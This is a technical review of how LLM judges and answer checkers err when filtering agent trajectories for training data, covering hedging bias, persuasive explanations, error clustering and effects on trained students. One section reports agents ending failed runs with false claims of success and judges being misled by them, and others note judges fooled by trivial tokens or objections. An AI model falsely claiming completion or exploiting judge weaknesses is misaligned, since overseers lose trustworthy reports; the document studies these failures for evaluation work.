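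The switch rate ranged from 5.6% for GPT-4o to 30.8% for Llama-3-8B when only the correct output expressed doubt, and from 3.0% to 11.6% when only the correct output expressed certainty. GPT-4o was the least sensitive judge when comparing two outputs, but in the question-answering part it was the second most sensitive to doubt in GPT-4's correct answers. A judge that is robust in the first setting may therefore still reject hedged answers when checking them against a reference.

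### Evidence from newer judges

No one seems to have directly repeated EMBER's reference-based test with newer judges. GPT-5 made very few errors in the tests by Lee and colleagues, but none of the answers in those tests were hedged.

Related studies do not settle the question. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models score job interview answers. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, and every model preferred the confident versions. This comparison doesn't show whether the models rewarded certainty or penalized doubt, and an interviewer may have reasons to care about tone that a fact-checker does not.

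*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes a test closer to factual grading. In one example, the correct answer plainly states that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death, while the wrong answer calls their growth "an indisputable fact". In a separate test, the wrong answer cites a research paper. Testing these separately is useful because a citation appears to offer evidence, whereas "indisputable" only adds emphasis.

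Words that add no evidence can still sway newer judges. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on tasks such as detecting unsafe or toxic text. Trivial changes, such as repeating the request or adding a random string, altered 2–9% of verdicts. Scripted objections altered 25–71%, and where labels were available, the changes usually made the verdict wrong. But the researchers chose items likely to leave judges uncertain, and they raised the objections after the first verdict. A trajectory filter normally uses the judge's first verdict without challenging it, so these rates don't carry over to it.

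### When an explanation accompanies the answer

Unlike a word such as "definitely", an explanation gives the judge reasons to accept an answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how explanations affect verdicts by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the explanation. Fourteen judges, given no reference answer, assessed answers to questions about images, including medical scans and charts. The main set had 84 correct and 96 incorrect answers.

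GPT-5.4 mini wrote the explanations. Some were plain justifications, some gave the reasoning that had produced the answer, and some used one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table shows averages across the judges.

| | No explanation | Plain justification | Reasoning | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

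Explanations made judges more willing to accept both correct and incorrect answers. To test whether they also affected how well judges could tell the two apart, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. If *w* is the share of incorrect answers that the judge rejects, *v* is the share of correct answers that it rejects, and *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, they are:

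discriminability: *d′* = *z*(*w*) − *z*(*v*)

criterion: *c* = ½[*z*(*w*) + *z*(*v*)]

A higher *d′* means the judge separates correct from incorrect answers better, and a lower *c* means it accepts answers more readily. Calculated from the averages for plain justifications, *c* fell from −0.46 to −0.84, while *d′* rose only from 0.54 to 0.61. When calculated separately for each judge, *c* fell by 0.39 on average and *d′* did not clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the extra correct acceptances nearly offset the extra wrong ones.

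Across the 41 techniques, ratings of how persuasive the language sounded did not correlate with the fall in rejections of wrong answers. Whether the explanation supports the particular answer does seem to matter. Generic text with no specific support made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter.

Two recent judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation, although Luna did not do so on a separate dataset.

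Confident or hesitant wording probably affects the verdict less when the judge has a short reference answer, because it can compare the two answers without deciding whether an argument is sound. Wording may still have some effect, since plausible reasoning sometimes misled the small judges in Laddha and colleagues' tests even when they had the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a more extreme failure, in which some judges accept answers with no content.

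### When an agent claims that the task is done

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls it a false success when an agent ends a failed run by announcing success. The paper covers 9,876 trajectories from tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which a program checks whether the agent changed a database correctly. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 ended with a false claim of success, such as that a refund had gone through. Another 753 were honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or passed the customer to a person. These labels were based on patterns in the closing message, and a human check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

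Five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then assessed a sample of 295 trajectories. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level, which Advani converted into a failure score. He measured the results with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

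No judge scored above 0.65 with any of the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, 0.640, when Advani removed the closing message, compared with 0.576 when the message was included. Removing the message raised the scores of four of the five judges, but never by more than 0.08, so the false claim was only part of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions.

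Advani also compared false successes with honest failures. Judges usually gave the honest failures higher failure scores, with an AUROC of only 0.18 to 0.30 for ranking the false successes higher. This shows that judges depend heavily on what the agent admits, but Advani overstates the result when he describes them as "anti-correlated with truth" on this distinction. Both groups had failed, so a judge that recognised every failure would score them about equally, giving an AUROC near 0.5. An agent's admission of failure is also good evidence that it failed.

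More direct evidence comes from a small test in which GPT-4o replaced the closing messages of 50 honest failures with confident claims of success, leaving the actions unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdicts on 11 of 45 trajectories (24%).

A false assessment from a supposed expert can still mislead a judge that has access to independent evidence. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge that could inspect a database confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, but it still marked the run as failed after receiving such an assessment. Its score was 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the assessment.

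These findings are only indirect evidence about short answers. The judges on tau2-bench had to determine from a long record whether the agent had changed a database correctly, and the agent's closing claim was relevant to that question. If the reference is "Lindau" and the agent answers "Bregenz", a claim to have finished the task is irrelevant to whether the names match. Such a claim could matter more when the comparison leaves room for judgement, such as when an answer is less precise than the reference and the agent adds that it has verified everything.

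### Showing the judge only the extracted answer

The main remedy is to give the judge only the extracted answer, without the surrounding certainty, doubt, explanations or claims of success. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which checks answers to difficult exam questions, uses a separate prompt to extract only the final answer from mathematical solutions.

Many prompts that mention an "extracted final answer" lack this separation. OpenResearcher's benchmark prompt gives a single judge the whole response and asks it to extract the answer itself. The prompts in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, and *SAGE* (2026), a method for generating training data for search agents, do the same. The instruction directs the judge towards the answer, but the surrounding text can still influence the verdict.

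Other developers show the judge everything and tell it what to ignore. *VerifyBench* (2025) instructs the judge to compare only the final results and ignore errors in the process. The rubric in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) requires consistency with the reference regardless of "style, length, and tone", and gives high scores to appropriate expressions of uncertainty. Such instructions are easy to add, but the warning in EMBER failed, so developers have reason to test them before relying on them.

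Extracting the answer separately can hide a hedge from the judge, as Handa and Azad's "Answer:" lines do, and it can distort the response in other ways. The examples below reuse the invented question about Ilse Maran's workshop, whose reference answer is "Lindau, 1931".

| Agent's response | Possible extracted answer | What the judge can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Probably Lindau in 1931, but I found only one source. | Lindau, 1931 | The doubt and the reason for it |
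| Either Lindau in 1931 or Bregenz in 1929. | Lindau, 1931 | The second candidate |
| Either Lindau in 1931 or Bregenz in 1929. | Lindau, 1931, Bregenz, 1929 | That these are alternatives |
| I can't be certain, but the register points to Lindau in 1931. | None | The answer |

In the second row, extraction turns an uncommitted guess into a correct answer. The third row follows the *HLE-Verified* prompt, which separates multiple answers with commas, so the judge could mistake the two alternatives for a single answer with several parts.

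The last row shows how the extractor, rather than the judge, can penalize hedged answers. The prompts in *LiveBrowseComp* and *SAGE* include an instruction to return "None" if the response contains no exact final answer. A language model might apply that instruction to a hedged answer, and the filter would then lose the trajectory before any comparison. Hedged answers would be under-represented in the kept set even if tone did not affect the judge's verdicts.

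A developer could avoid much of this loss by having the extractor return the answer the response settles on, any other candidates it leaves open, and any stated doubt. The judge would see only the answer, and ordinary code would apply the grading rule to the rest. The extractor could still misjudge whether the response commits to an answer, but the developer could check its output separately from the judge's verdict.

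## Calculating how checker errors change the kept set

The number of wrong trajectories in the training data depends on the checker's error rates on single answers, how often the teacher is right, and whether the checker repeats a mistake across runs of the same question. None of the recipes described so far has hand-checked labels for its kept set, so that set's quality has to be calculated from error rates that are assumed or taken from elsewhere.

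### The precision formula

Let *p* be the solve rate, *a* the false-positive rate and *b* the false-negative rate. A share *p* of all runs is correct, and the checker accepts 1 − *b* of those. A share 1 − *p* is wrong, and the checker accepts *a* of those. The share of all runs that it accepts, which is the measured solve rate, is therefore:

*m* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Precision is the correct part of *m* divided by the whole:

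precision = *p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same ratio for systems that sample several answers and submit one that a verifier accepts. (His *a* stands for *p*(1 − *b*), not for the false-positive rate.)

The table applies the formula to three checkers. The first is the example checker from the opening section, with *a* = 5% and *b* = 10%. The second uses rates that Feng and colleagues measured for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as a yes-or-no judge with reference answers. It accepted 2.7% of factually wrong answers and rejected 19.8% of factually correct ones, the latter partly because references were incomplete. The third uses the worst rates that Lee and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B, *a* = 30.6% and *b* = 0.6%.

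| True solve rate | Example: share of runs accepted | Example: precision | DeepSeek judge: precision | Qwen2.5-72B at its worst: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81.5% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 96.7% |
| 0.567 | 53.2% | 95.9% | 97.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.2 | 22.0% | 81.8% | 88.1% | 44.8% |
| 0.05 | 9.3% | 48.6% | 61.0% | 14.6% |

When questions are harder, more of the runs are wrong, so the same checker accepts more wrong runs and fewer correct ones. Out of 100 runs at a solve rate of 0.9, the example checker accepts an average of 81 correct runs and 0.5 wrong ones. At a solve rate of 0.05, it accepts an average of 4.5 correct runs and 4.75 wrong ones.

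Writing the formula in odds shows which error matters more:

precision / (1 − precision) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *b*) / *a*]

Acceptance by the example checker multiplies the odds that a run is correct by 0.9/0.05, or 18. Halving the false-negative rate raises this factor only to 19, while halving the false-positive rate doubles it to 36. At a solve rate of 0.05, the first change raises precision from 48.6% to 50% and the second raises it to 65%, because false negatives mainly reduce the number of correct runs the developer keeps.

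The solve rate of 0.567 in the table is OpenResearcher's measured rate *m*, not the true rate *p*. If OpenResearcher's checker had the example's error rates, the equation for *m* would give a true solve rate of 61% and a precision of 96.5%, so about 1,900 of the 55,000 kept trajectories would have wrong answers. This is similar to the nearest measurement on factual questions, by Feng and colleagues, who estimate that about 4% of the EVOUNA answers labelled correct by comparison with a reference are factually wrong.

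### When the error rates change too

Assuming constant error rates is a simplification. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. The judges accepted correct answers more reliably on easy questions and caught fewer of the mistakes that strong models made. Gupta and Joshi cite figures for both effects. False negatives rose from 0.6% in the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% in the hardest, and the share of wrong answers that a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the answering model became stronger.

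With a false-negative rate of 49%, the example checker's precision at a solve rate of 0.05 would fall from 49% to 35%. But these judges had to decide whether an answer was right without a reference answer. The checker in a trajectory filter compares two names, which is not obviously harder when the question is hard, so the effect should be smaller there.

Research on code seems to disagree about whether a stronger teacher makes the kept set cleaner. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran more thorough tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and found that programs from weaker models failed more often. Using the same released data, Iyengar found that 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the ordinary tests, compared with 31% of wrong programs from GPT-4o.

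The two results are consistent because they use different denominators. Suppose, with invented solve rates, that the weak model is right 5% of the time and the strong one 85%, and that the tests reject no correct program. The precision of the passing programs is then 78% for the weak model and 95% for the strong one. The strong model's precision is higher, even though the tests miss a larger share of its mistakes, because it makes far fewer of them.

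### From single runs to whole questions

Suppose the teacher gets a question wrong in all 16 attempts. If the example checker's errors are independent, it rejects all 16 with probability 0.95^16, or 44%, so there is a 56% chance that it keeps at least one wrong run. With 64 attempts, that chance rises to 96%. Stroebl and colleagues point out more generally that resampling can't lower the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, and they warn that training data selected this way may include mislabelled examples.

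Checker errors are often not independent across runs, because the checker compares every run with the same reference. A string rule that rejects "Bombay" when the reference is "Mumbai" will reject it in every run that gives that answer, and a word-overlap rule that accepts "March 14, 1962" when the reference is "March 15, 1962" will accept it every time the teacher gives that date.

The next table shows how much this matters for a question with 16 wrong runs. The average false-positive rate is 5% in every row, so the checker keeps 0.8 wrong runs per question on average. The middle row assumes that each question has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution with a within-question correlation of 0.53.

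| Errors on runs of the same question | Chance that at least one wrong run is kept | Average number kept when any are |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 56% | 1.4 |
| Correlation of 0.53 | 15% | 5.4 |
| The same for all 16 runs | 5% | 16 |

False negatives follow the same pattern. With independent errors at 10%, a question that the teacher always answers correctly loses one or two of its 16 runs and almost never disappears. If the checker instead accepts or rejects all 16 runs together, one such question in ten disappears and the others lose nothing. The overall error rate is the same in both cases, but the second removes whole subjects from the training data.

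### How strongly errors cluster

The correlation of 0.53 comes from math problems. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) studied 24,998 groups of eight answers, each group sampled from Qwen2.5-1.5B on one problem. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question. Four string and number rules checked the answers. A correlation of 0 would mean that errors fall on groups at random, and 1 would mean that a rule errs on either all eight answers in a group or none.

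With *k* runs per question and a correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent runs that would carry as much information about checker error is:

effective number = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

Eight runs with a correlation of 0.53 are equivalent to 1.70 independent runs. By the same formula, doubling the number of runs to 16 would raise this only to 1.79.

The correlation depends on the form of the answer. It was about zero for units and percent signs, 0.47 for fractions, 0.59 for other symbolic expressions and 0.69 for square roots. An answer may omit its unit in one run and include it in the next, but a rule that can't interpret a formula is likely to fail on it in several runs. Incomplete results from a larger model gave an overall correlation of 0.66.

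Xin warns that the correlation may partly reflect shared difficulty. If some questions have higher error rates than others, pooling them produces a positive correlation even when errors on any one question are independent. It is also unclear what Xin counted as an error. Xin calculated the correlation from the rules' verdicts and the reference answers, without the human labels collected for another part of the paper, and doesn't explain how the calculation separates correct answers that the rules rejected from wrong answers. If it counted both as errors, the correlation of 0.53 would largely measure how hard the questions were.

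For factual answers, judging the same answer twice gives better evidence of whether errors are random. The DeepSeek judge in the first table rejected 19.8% of correct answers. If those rejections were random, two passes over the same correct answers would disagree about 32% of the time. Feng and colleagues found an average difference of 0.018, on a scale from 0 to 1, between two passes over their 998 answers, so roughly 2% of verdicts changed. Nearly all of the judge's mistakes were therefore repeatable. When several runs of a question end in the same wording, they will usually get the same verdict, whether or not it is correct.

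Iyengar found a related pattern across different judges on a mathematics benchmark, where a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. These judges were meant to choose among answers at inference time without a reference answer, so the proportion is weak evidence about a trajectory filter.

### What OpenResearcher's solve rates reveal

OpenResearcher's questions differ widely in difficulty. Li and colleagues found that measured solve rates peaked near 0%, with over 20% of questions, and near 100%, with about 30%. The median was 68.8%. If every question had the average rate of 56.7%, almost all would have at least one accepted run in 16, but only 79.2% did. The split is similar in mathematics data that Iyengar analysed, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded on 27% of attempts on average but almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

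These figures rule out the example checker with independent errors. With it, a question's expected acceptance rate would lie between 5%, if the teacher were never right, and 90%, if it were always right. For the average to be 56.7%, at most 39% of questions could have the 5% rate, and 44% of those would have no accepted run. That is 17% of all questions, and any less extreme spread of solve rates gives a lower figure. The reported share is 20.8%, so OpenResearcher's false-positive rate must be below 5%, or its errors must cluster by question, or both.

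The calculation also shows that a measured pass rate of zero can have several causes. The teacher may never have found the answer, or it may have been right all 16 times and been rejected because the reference was wrong, the reference lacked an alias, or the judge overruled a reference that contradicted the judge's training. A zero can also occur by chance, since a question whose runs pass 17% of the time has about a 5% chance of no acceptances in 16 runs.

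Questions with bad references are concentrated among those with no accepted run. Suppose 3% of OpenResearcher's 6,000 references were so wrong that no run could match them. All 180 of those questions would be among the roughly 1,250 with no accepted run, making up 14% of that group. A developer who discards the whole group as "too hard" would lose 180 questions that the teacher may have answered correctly. An acceptance rate of 100% is also ambiguous, because the teacher may repeat a slightly wrong answer that the checker always accepts.

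Reducing the distribution to three groups of questions makes it easier to see where the wrong runs come from. The table assumes 6,000 questions with 16 runs each, the example checker, and true solve rates of 0%, 53.4% and 100%, which average 56.7% across the questions.

| Group | Questions | Correct runs kept | Wrong runs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 1,200 | 0 | 960 |
| Sometimes solved | 3,000 | 23,070 | 1,120 |
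| Always solved | 1,800 | 25,920 | 0 |

Overall, 4.1% of the kept runs are wrong, the same as if every question had the average solve rate. But the wrong runs are concentrated in questions the teacher never solved, which supply less than 2% of the kept set and 46% of its wrong runs. Questions the teacher always solved make up 30% of all questions and about half of the kept runs, and they would be overrepresented even with a perfect checker.

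### Which runs are over- and under-represented

Checkers also favour some kinds of correct answer over others. Suppose a share *w* of the correct runs has some trait, such as a hedged answer, and the checker rejects *b*₁ of these and *b*₂ of the other correct runs. The trait's share among the correct runs kept is:

*w*(1 − *b*₁) / [*w*(1 − *b*₁) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *b*₂)]

In the EMBER tests, GPT-4o rejected 7.3% of correct answers with neutral wording and 26.3% of correct answers that expressed doubt. If a fifth of a teacher's correct runs ended in answers that expressed doubt, those runs would make up 16.6% of the correct runs GPT-4o kept. With Llama-3-8B, which had rejection rates of 5.0% and 52.2%, their share would be 11.2%.

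The direction of the bias is fairly clear for several traits, though the evidence varies:

| Trait of a correct run | Effect of the check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The entity has names missing from the alias list | Under-represented with string rules | Inferred from low alias coverage |
| The reference contradicts what the judge learned | Under-represented with many judges | Measured with altered references |
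| The answer uses another language or notation | Under-represented with rule checkers | Measured in reinforcement learning |
| The answer is a full sentence | Under-represented with exact match | Measured on factual answers |
| The answer is hedged | Under-represented with the judges tested | Measured on factual answers, with older judges |
| The run is long | Under-represented even with a perfect checker | Measured on research agents |

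Gupta and Joshi report that language, formatting and notation were the most common reasons for wrong rejections in the audit of 226,000 rejected responses. A research agent could have the same problem with foreign-language sources. If a string rule rejects "München" for "Munich", the kept set will contain fewer runs that used German pages, even though those pages may be the best sources on a German subject. This is an inference, because the audit didn't cover search agents.

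Run length needs separate treatment, because most of the shift towards short runs is not caused by checker errors. In OpenResearcher, the median accepted run used 24 tool calls and the median rejected run used 79. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found a similar pattern outside research agents: correct samples were shorter than incorrect ones in every workload tested, and inputs with lower pass rates led to longer outputs. Hard questions take longer and fail more often, so even a perfect check on answers shifts the kept set towards short runs.

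A length filter can have the opposite effect. *OffSeeker* (2026), a recipe for research agents, discards trajectories shorter than 8,192 tokens, because they usually belong to overly simple tasks, and those longer than 131,072. A language model then checks whether the answer means the same as the reference. If the short runs are mostly correct, removing them lowers the average solve rate of the rest, so by the precision formula the same checker leaves a larger share of wrong answers in the kept set. The minimum length may still be worthwhile, but it makes the checker's false-positive rate more important.

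### Capping runs and choosing middling questions

Since easy questions supply so many of the kept runs, a developer may want to cap the number of runs per question. Iyengar gives an exact result for the strictest cap, where the developer keeps one accepted run at random. With *N* attempts and independent errors, the chance that a question contributes a correct run is:

precision × [1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*]

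Here, precision and *m* are the values for that question. Another common filter keeps only questions with a middling solve rate, because the others are considered too easy or too hard. The next table applies both filters to the three groups above. The whole-question columns assume that the checker accepts all wrong answers on 5% of questions, rejects all correct answers on 10%, and makes no other mistakes.

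| What the developer keeps | Independent errors: runs kept | Independent errors: wrong | Whole-question errors: runs kept | Whole-question errors: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every accepted run | 51,100 | 4.1% | 51,100 | 4.1% |
| One accepted run per question | 5,500 | 14.8% | 4,400 | 3.1% |
| All accepted runs from questions with 4 to 12 acceptances | 25,100 | 4.5% | 21,300 | 0.5% |

With independent errors, the cap more than triples the share of wrong runs. It reduces a question that the teacher always solves from about 14 kept runs to one, while an unsolved question with a single false positive keeps its one wrong run. The wrong share under the cap also rises with the number of attempts, from 7.3% with four to 14.8% with 16 and 21.7% with 64, because each extra attempt at an unsolved question is another chance for a false positive.

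With whole-question errors, the cap helps a little because it reduces 16 copies of the same mistake to one. To tell whether a cap will improve the data or make it worse, a developer needs to know how the errors cluster as well as the overall error rates. The result also depends on which run is kept. The formula assumes a random pick, but *HyperEyes* prefers the shortest successful run, which may have a different chance of being wrong.

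The middling filter does well against both independent errors and errors that affect every run of a question. A question with 16 wrong runs has less than a 1% chance of four or more independent false positives. If the checker accepts or rejects every run, the question's acceptance rate is 100% or zero, so the filter excludes it. However, the filter also removes about half of the accepted runs, and nearly all of those removed are correct.

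The 0.5% in the last row is too optimistic because a checker usually errs on a particular answer, not on every wrong answer to a question. Suppose the teacher gives the same near-miss in 6 of 16 runs and scattered wrong answers in the other 10. If the checker accepts only the near-miss, the measured solve rate is 37.5%, so the question looks ideal for training even though every kept run is wrong. A wrong reference answer has the same effect when some runs repeat its mistake and the others reach the correct answer. The developer therefore still has to look at which answers the checker accepted on questions with middling solve rates.

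### What happens over repeated rounds

Some developers may train a student on the kept set, use that student as the next teacher and filter again. If, as in the earlier example of listed guesses, the student copies the proportions in its training data and acceptance rates stay fixed, each round multiplies the odds of a trait by the same factor, the acceptance rate of runs with the trait divided by that of runs without it. With GPT-4o's rejection rates from EMBER, hedged answers would fall from 20% of correct runs to 11% after three rounds.

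Random checker errors don't build up in this model, because each round removes most of the wrong answers that the previous round accepted. The example checker multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 18 in each round, so a solve rate of 5% rises to 49% after one round and 94% after two.

Repeated errors on particular answers can compound. Suppose a teacher answers a question correctly half the time and gives a near-miss the other half. The checker accepts every near-miss but rejects half of the correct runs because they use an alias it lacks. If the student reproduces the kept answers in the same proportions and generates the runs for the next round, correct answers fall to 33% of the kept runs after one round, 20% after two and 11% after three. In practice a student learns from thousands of questions at once and copies the answers to each less exactly, so the effect could be weaker. It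 could also be stronger if the same checker flaw affects many questions.

The nearest measurements come from reinforcement learning without reference answers, where the model's own majority answer serves as the label. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. The label in that setup changes with the model, so the model's mistakes can become the standard for judging its later answers. A stored reference stays fixed, which should slow any such decline, but none of these studies measured how a research agent's kept set changes over several rounds of rejection sampling.

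## What wrongly kept and wrongly discarded trajectories do to the trained agent

Keeping a few percent of trajectories with wrong answers probably does little harm to a student's accuracy after one round of training. In the most direct test, a research agent learned about as much from incorrect trajectories as from correct ones. Repeated training against the same checker is riskier, because the model can learn to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts.

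### Correct, incorrect and mixed trajectories

Li and colleagues trained the same student three times, changing only the trajectories, and tested each version on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus.

| Training trajectories | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct only | 54.81% |
| Incorrect only | 55.06% |
| Mixed | 54.46% |

The best and worst versions differ by about five questions, and Li and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the ranking. They explain that failed runs still show the student how to structure a search, order its tool use, inspect evidence and decide when to stop.

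This is plausible because the student learns from everything the teacher wrote, including its reasoning and tool calls. A failed run averages about 72 tool calls, and the wrong answer is only a few words at the end.

The scores are given in decimals, but with 830 questions the test could easily miss a true difference of 4 or 5 points between two versions. Li and colleagues also don't report repeating the training with different random seeds, and changing the seed can shift a score by another point or so.

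The sets also differ in ways other than correctness. The correct-only set had about 55,000 trajectories, but Li and colleagues don't give sizes for the other two. If the incorrect-only set contained every rejected run, it had about 42,000 trajectories with 3.0 million tool calls, compared with 2.1 million in the correct-only set. The rejected runs also came from harder questions on average. Training on long, hard searches may help on BrowseComp-Plus, which could have offset some of the harm from the wrong answers.

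Checker errors also make the comparison harder to interpret. If OpenResearcher's checker had the error rates of the earlier example (5% false positives and 10% false negatives), about 14% of the runs it marked incorrect would actually be correct. The format filter also removed unfinished runs, so the experiment doesn't show what training on those would do.

The result still gives a rough limit on the damage. Suppose training only on incorrect runs really lowers the student's score by 5 points, and the harm is proportional to the share of incorrect runs. A kept set with 4% wrong answers would then lower the score by 0.2 points, far too little for this benchmark to detect.

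### What the accuracy figures leave out

The comparison used one teacher, one student and one benchmark, and measured only the student's accuracy. Two equally accurate students can behave very differently when they are wrong. For example, one might report that it found only weak evidence, while the other names a person with complete confidence.

Wrongly kept runs could plausibly affect how the trained agent reports confidence. OpenResearcher's prompt tells the agent to end with an exact answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. If the teacher guesses wrongly, reports 95% confidence and passes the check, the student learns to report high confidence after a weak search. The incorrect-only set should contain many more such examples, unless the teacher's confidence was low whenever it was wrong.

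None of the three students was trained on runs in which the teacher failed to reach a conclusive answer, so all of them may have learned to answer regardless of the evidence. A benchmark that gives no credit for refusing to answer would not reveal this.

Li and colleagues report only accuracy in their comparison, but their judge already extracts a confidence score from each response. They could use these scores to check calibration (whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time) without running the agents again.

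### Filtering answers in mathematics

The OpenThoughts project, which builds open training data for reasoning models, also found no benefit from filtering by answer. Its experiments, reported in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, used mathematics, code and science questions, with no search or other tools. For each filter, the team generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1, applied the filter and trained a 7-billion-parameter student model on 31,600 of the answers that remained.

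A student trained on a random half of the answers to mathematics questions averaged 41.6 across eight benchmarks, while one trained on answers that a GPT model had verified averaged 40.0. The standard errors were 0.4 and 0.5, so the whole difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Training on all 63,200 answers gave 41.9, and the team decided not to filter answers.

Verification may have hurt because it shifted the data towards easy questions. The same project found that selecting difficult questions, or questions that lead to long responses, raised average scores by several points. A filter on correct answers tends to favor easy questions, since models answer them correctly more often. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

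In the same experiment, discarding a random half of the answers lowered the average by 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. A checker that randomly rejects 10% of correct runs should therefore do little damage to a large training set. Losing every run on certain subjects, or most hedged answers, could matter more, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Failed runs in coding

Filtering by correctness did help in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a paper from JetBrains Research. The agents tried to fix software bugs, and a fix counted as successful if it passed a set of tests. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter student model on different combinations of successful and failed runs and evaluated each version seven times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues.

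| Training runs | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed | 27.7% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed, with harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful, and 5,000 failed with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |

Removing the failed runs from the mixture raised the score by 2.4 points, even though it halved the training data. The advantage of successful over failed runs is less certain than it appears in the table, which uses the lowest of three results from training on the failed runs (28.8%, 27.7% and 29.1%). Against their average of 28.5%, the advantage falls from 3.2 points to 2.4. Two versions trained with different seeds differed by 1.1 points on average, so the remaining advantage is probably real but small.

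Masking lets the student read a harmful step without learning to produce it. Training normally adds up a loss for every word the teacher wrote, and masking sets that loss to zero for the chosen steps. The student can still learn how the teacher recovered from a mistake.

Claude 4 Sonnet chose the steps to mask, at a cost of $660 for 5,000 trajectories. On 444 steps that people had labelled, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not harmful. Masking steps in failed runs still helped, but when steps in successful runs were masked too, the score fell from 32.2% to 29.4%, perhaps because many of those steps were useful.

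*SWE-Lego* (2026), another recipe for coding agents, masks steps more cautiously. It searches the terminal output for error messages and masks the step that caused each one, except when the agent was deliberately reproducing a bug or running tests. This added more than 2 points. The same method could mask a search agent's malformed tool calls, but it would miss misread pages, because they produce no error message.

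### Rating the steps of a search run

*SRR-Judge* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies step ratings to search agents. Its judge scores each step from 1 to 5 for clarity, logic, choice of search query and coverage of the question. To generate training data, the agent proposes five versions of each step and continues with the one the judge rates highest. If none scores well enough, the judge rewrites the best one.

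The team compared this method with ordinary selection by final answer. Both versions started from the same fine-tuned student and used a similar amount of data. The table shows average accuracy over three test runs.

| Training data | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting student | 12.6% | 31.8% | 52.7% |
| Selected by final answer only | 13.9% | 32.8% | 56.5% |
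| Steps rated and rewritten, then selected by final answer | 15.1% | 36.5% | 59.7% |

The step ratings improved all three scores, although the 1.2-point gain on BrowseComp is smaller than the variation between test runs. The experiment doesn't show that step ratings can replace the answer check, since both methods discarded runs with wrong answers. It also doesn't show that choosing better runs caused the improvement, because the judge also wrote some of the steps.

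The ratings aren't independent of the final answer either. When Zhang and colleagues trained the judge, they removed trajectories whose average rating conflicted with the answer's correctness. The judge may therefore have learned partly to predict whether the answer is correct, and its average rating correlates with correctness at 0.48.

A strong teacher may not benefit from this judge. When the judge revised the steps of DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger agent than the student, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, including from 20.7% to 17.0% on BrowseComp.

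### Why the studies seem to disagree

JetBrains' blog post on *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* separates two benefits of training on a teacher's runs. Any run can teach the student how a stronger model reasons and uses tools, but learning to choose actions that lead to success requires selecting successful runs. The first benefit was much larger in the coding experiment, where training on successful runs raised the base model's score by about 24 points and training on failed runs alone raised it by about 21.

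If selection also adds 2 or 3 points for search agents, OpenResearcher's test would probably not have detected the gain, so the two studies may agree.

The tasks themselves may also differ in how harmful it is to copy a failed run. A failed coding run often contains edits that break a program, and a student that copies them will break other programs. In OpenResearcher, failed runs differed from successful ones mainly in making more searches (48.8 on average, compared with 22.1). Copying extra searches wastes time but does less damage than copying a bad edit.

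Question difficulty could explain the rest. Filtering by answer removes both mistakes and hard questions, so its net effect depends on which matters more for the benchmark. To separate the two effects, a team could take one accepted and one rejected run of similar length from each question, train one student on the accepted runs and another on the rejected runs, and repeat the training with several seeds, but none of these studies did so.

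### Random errors in reinforcement learning

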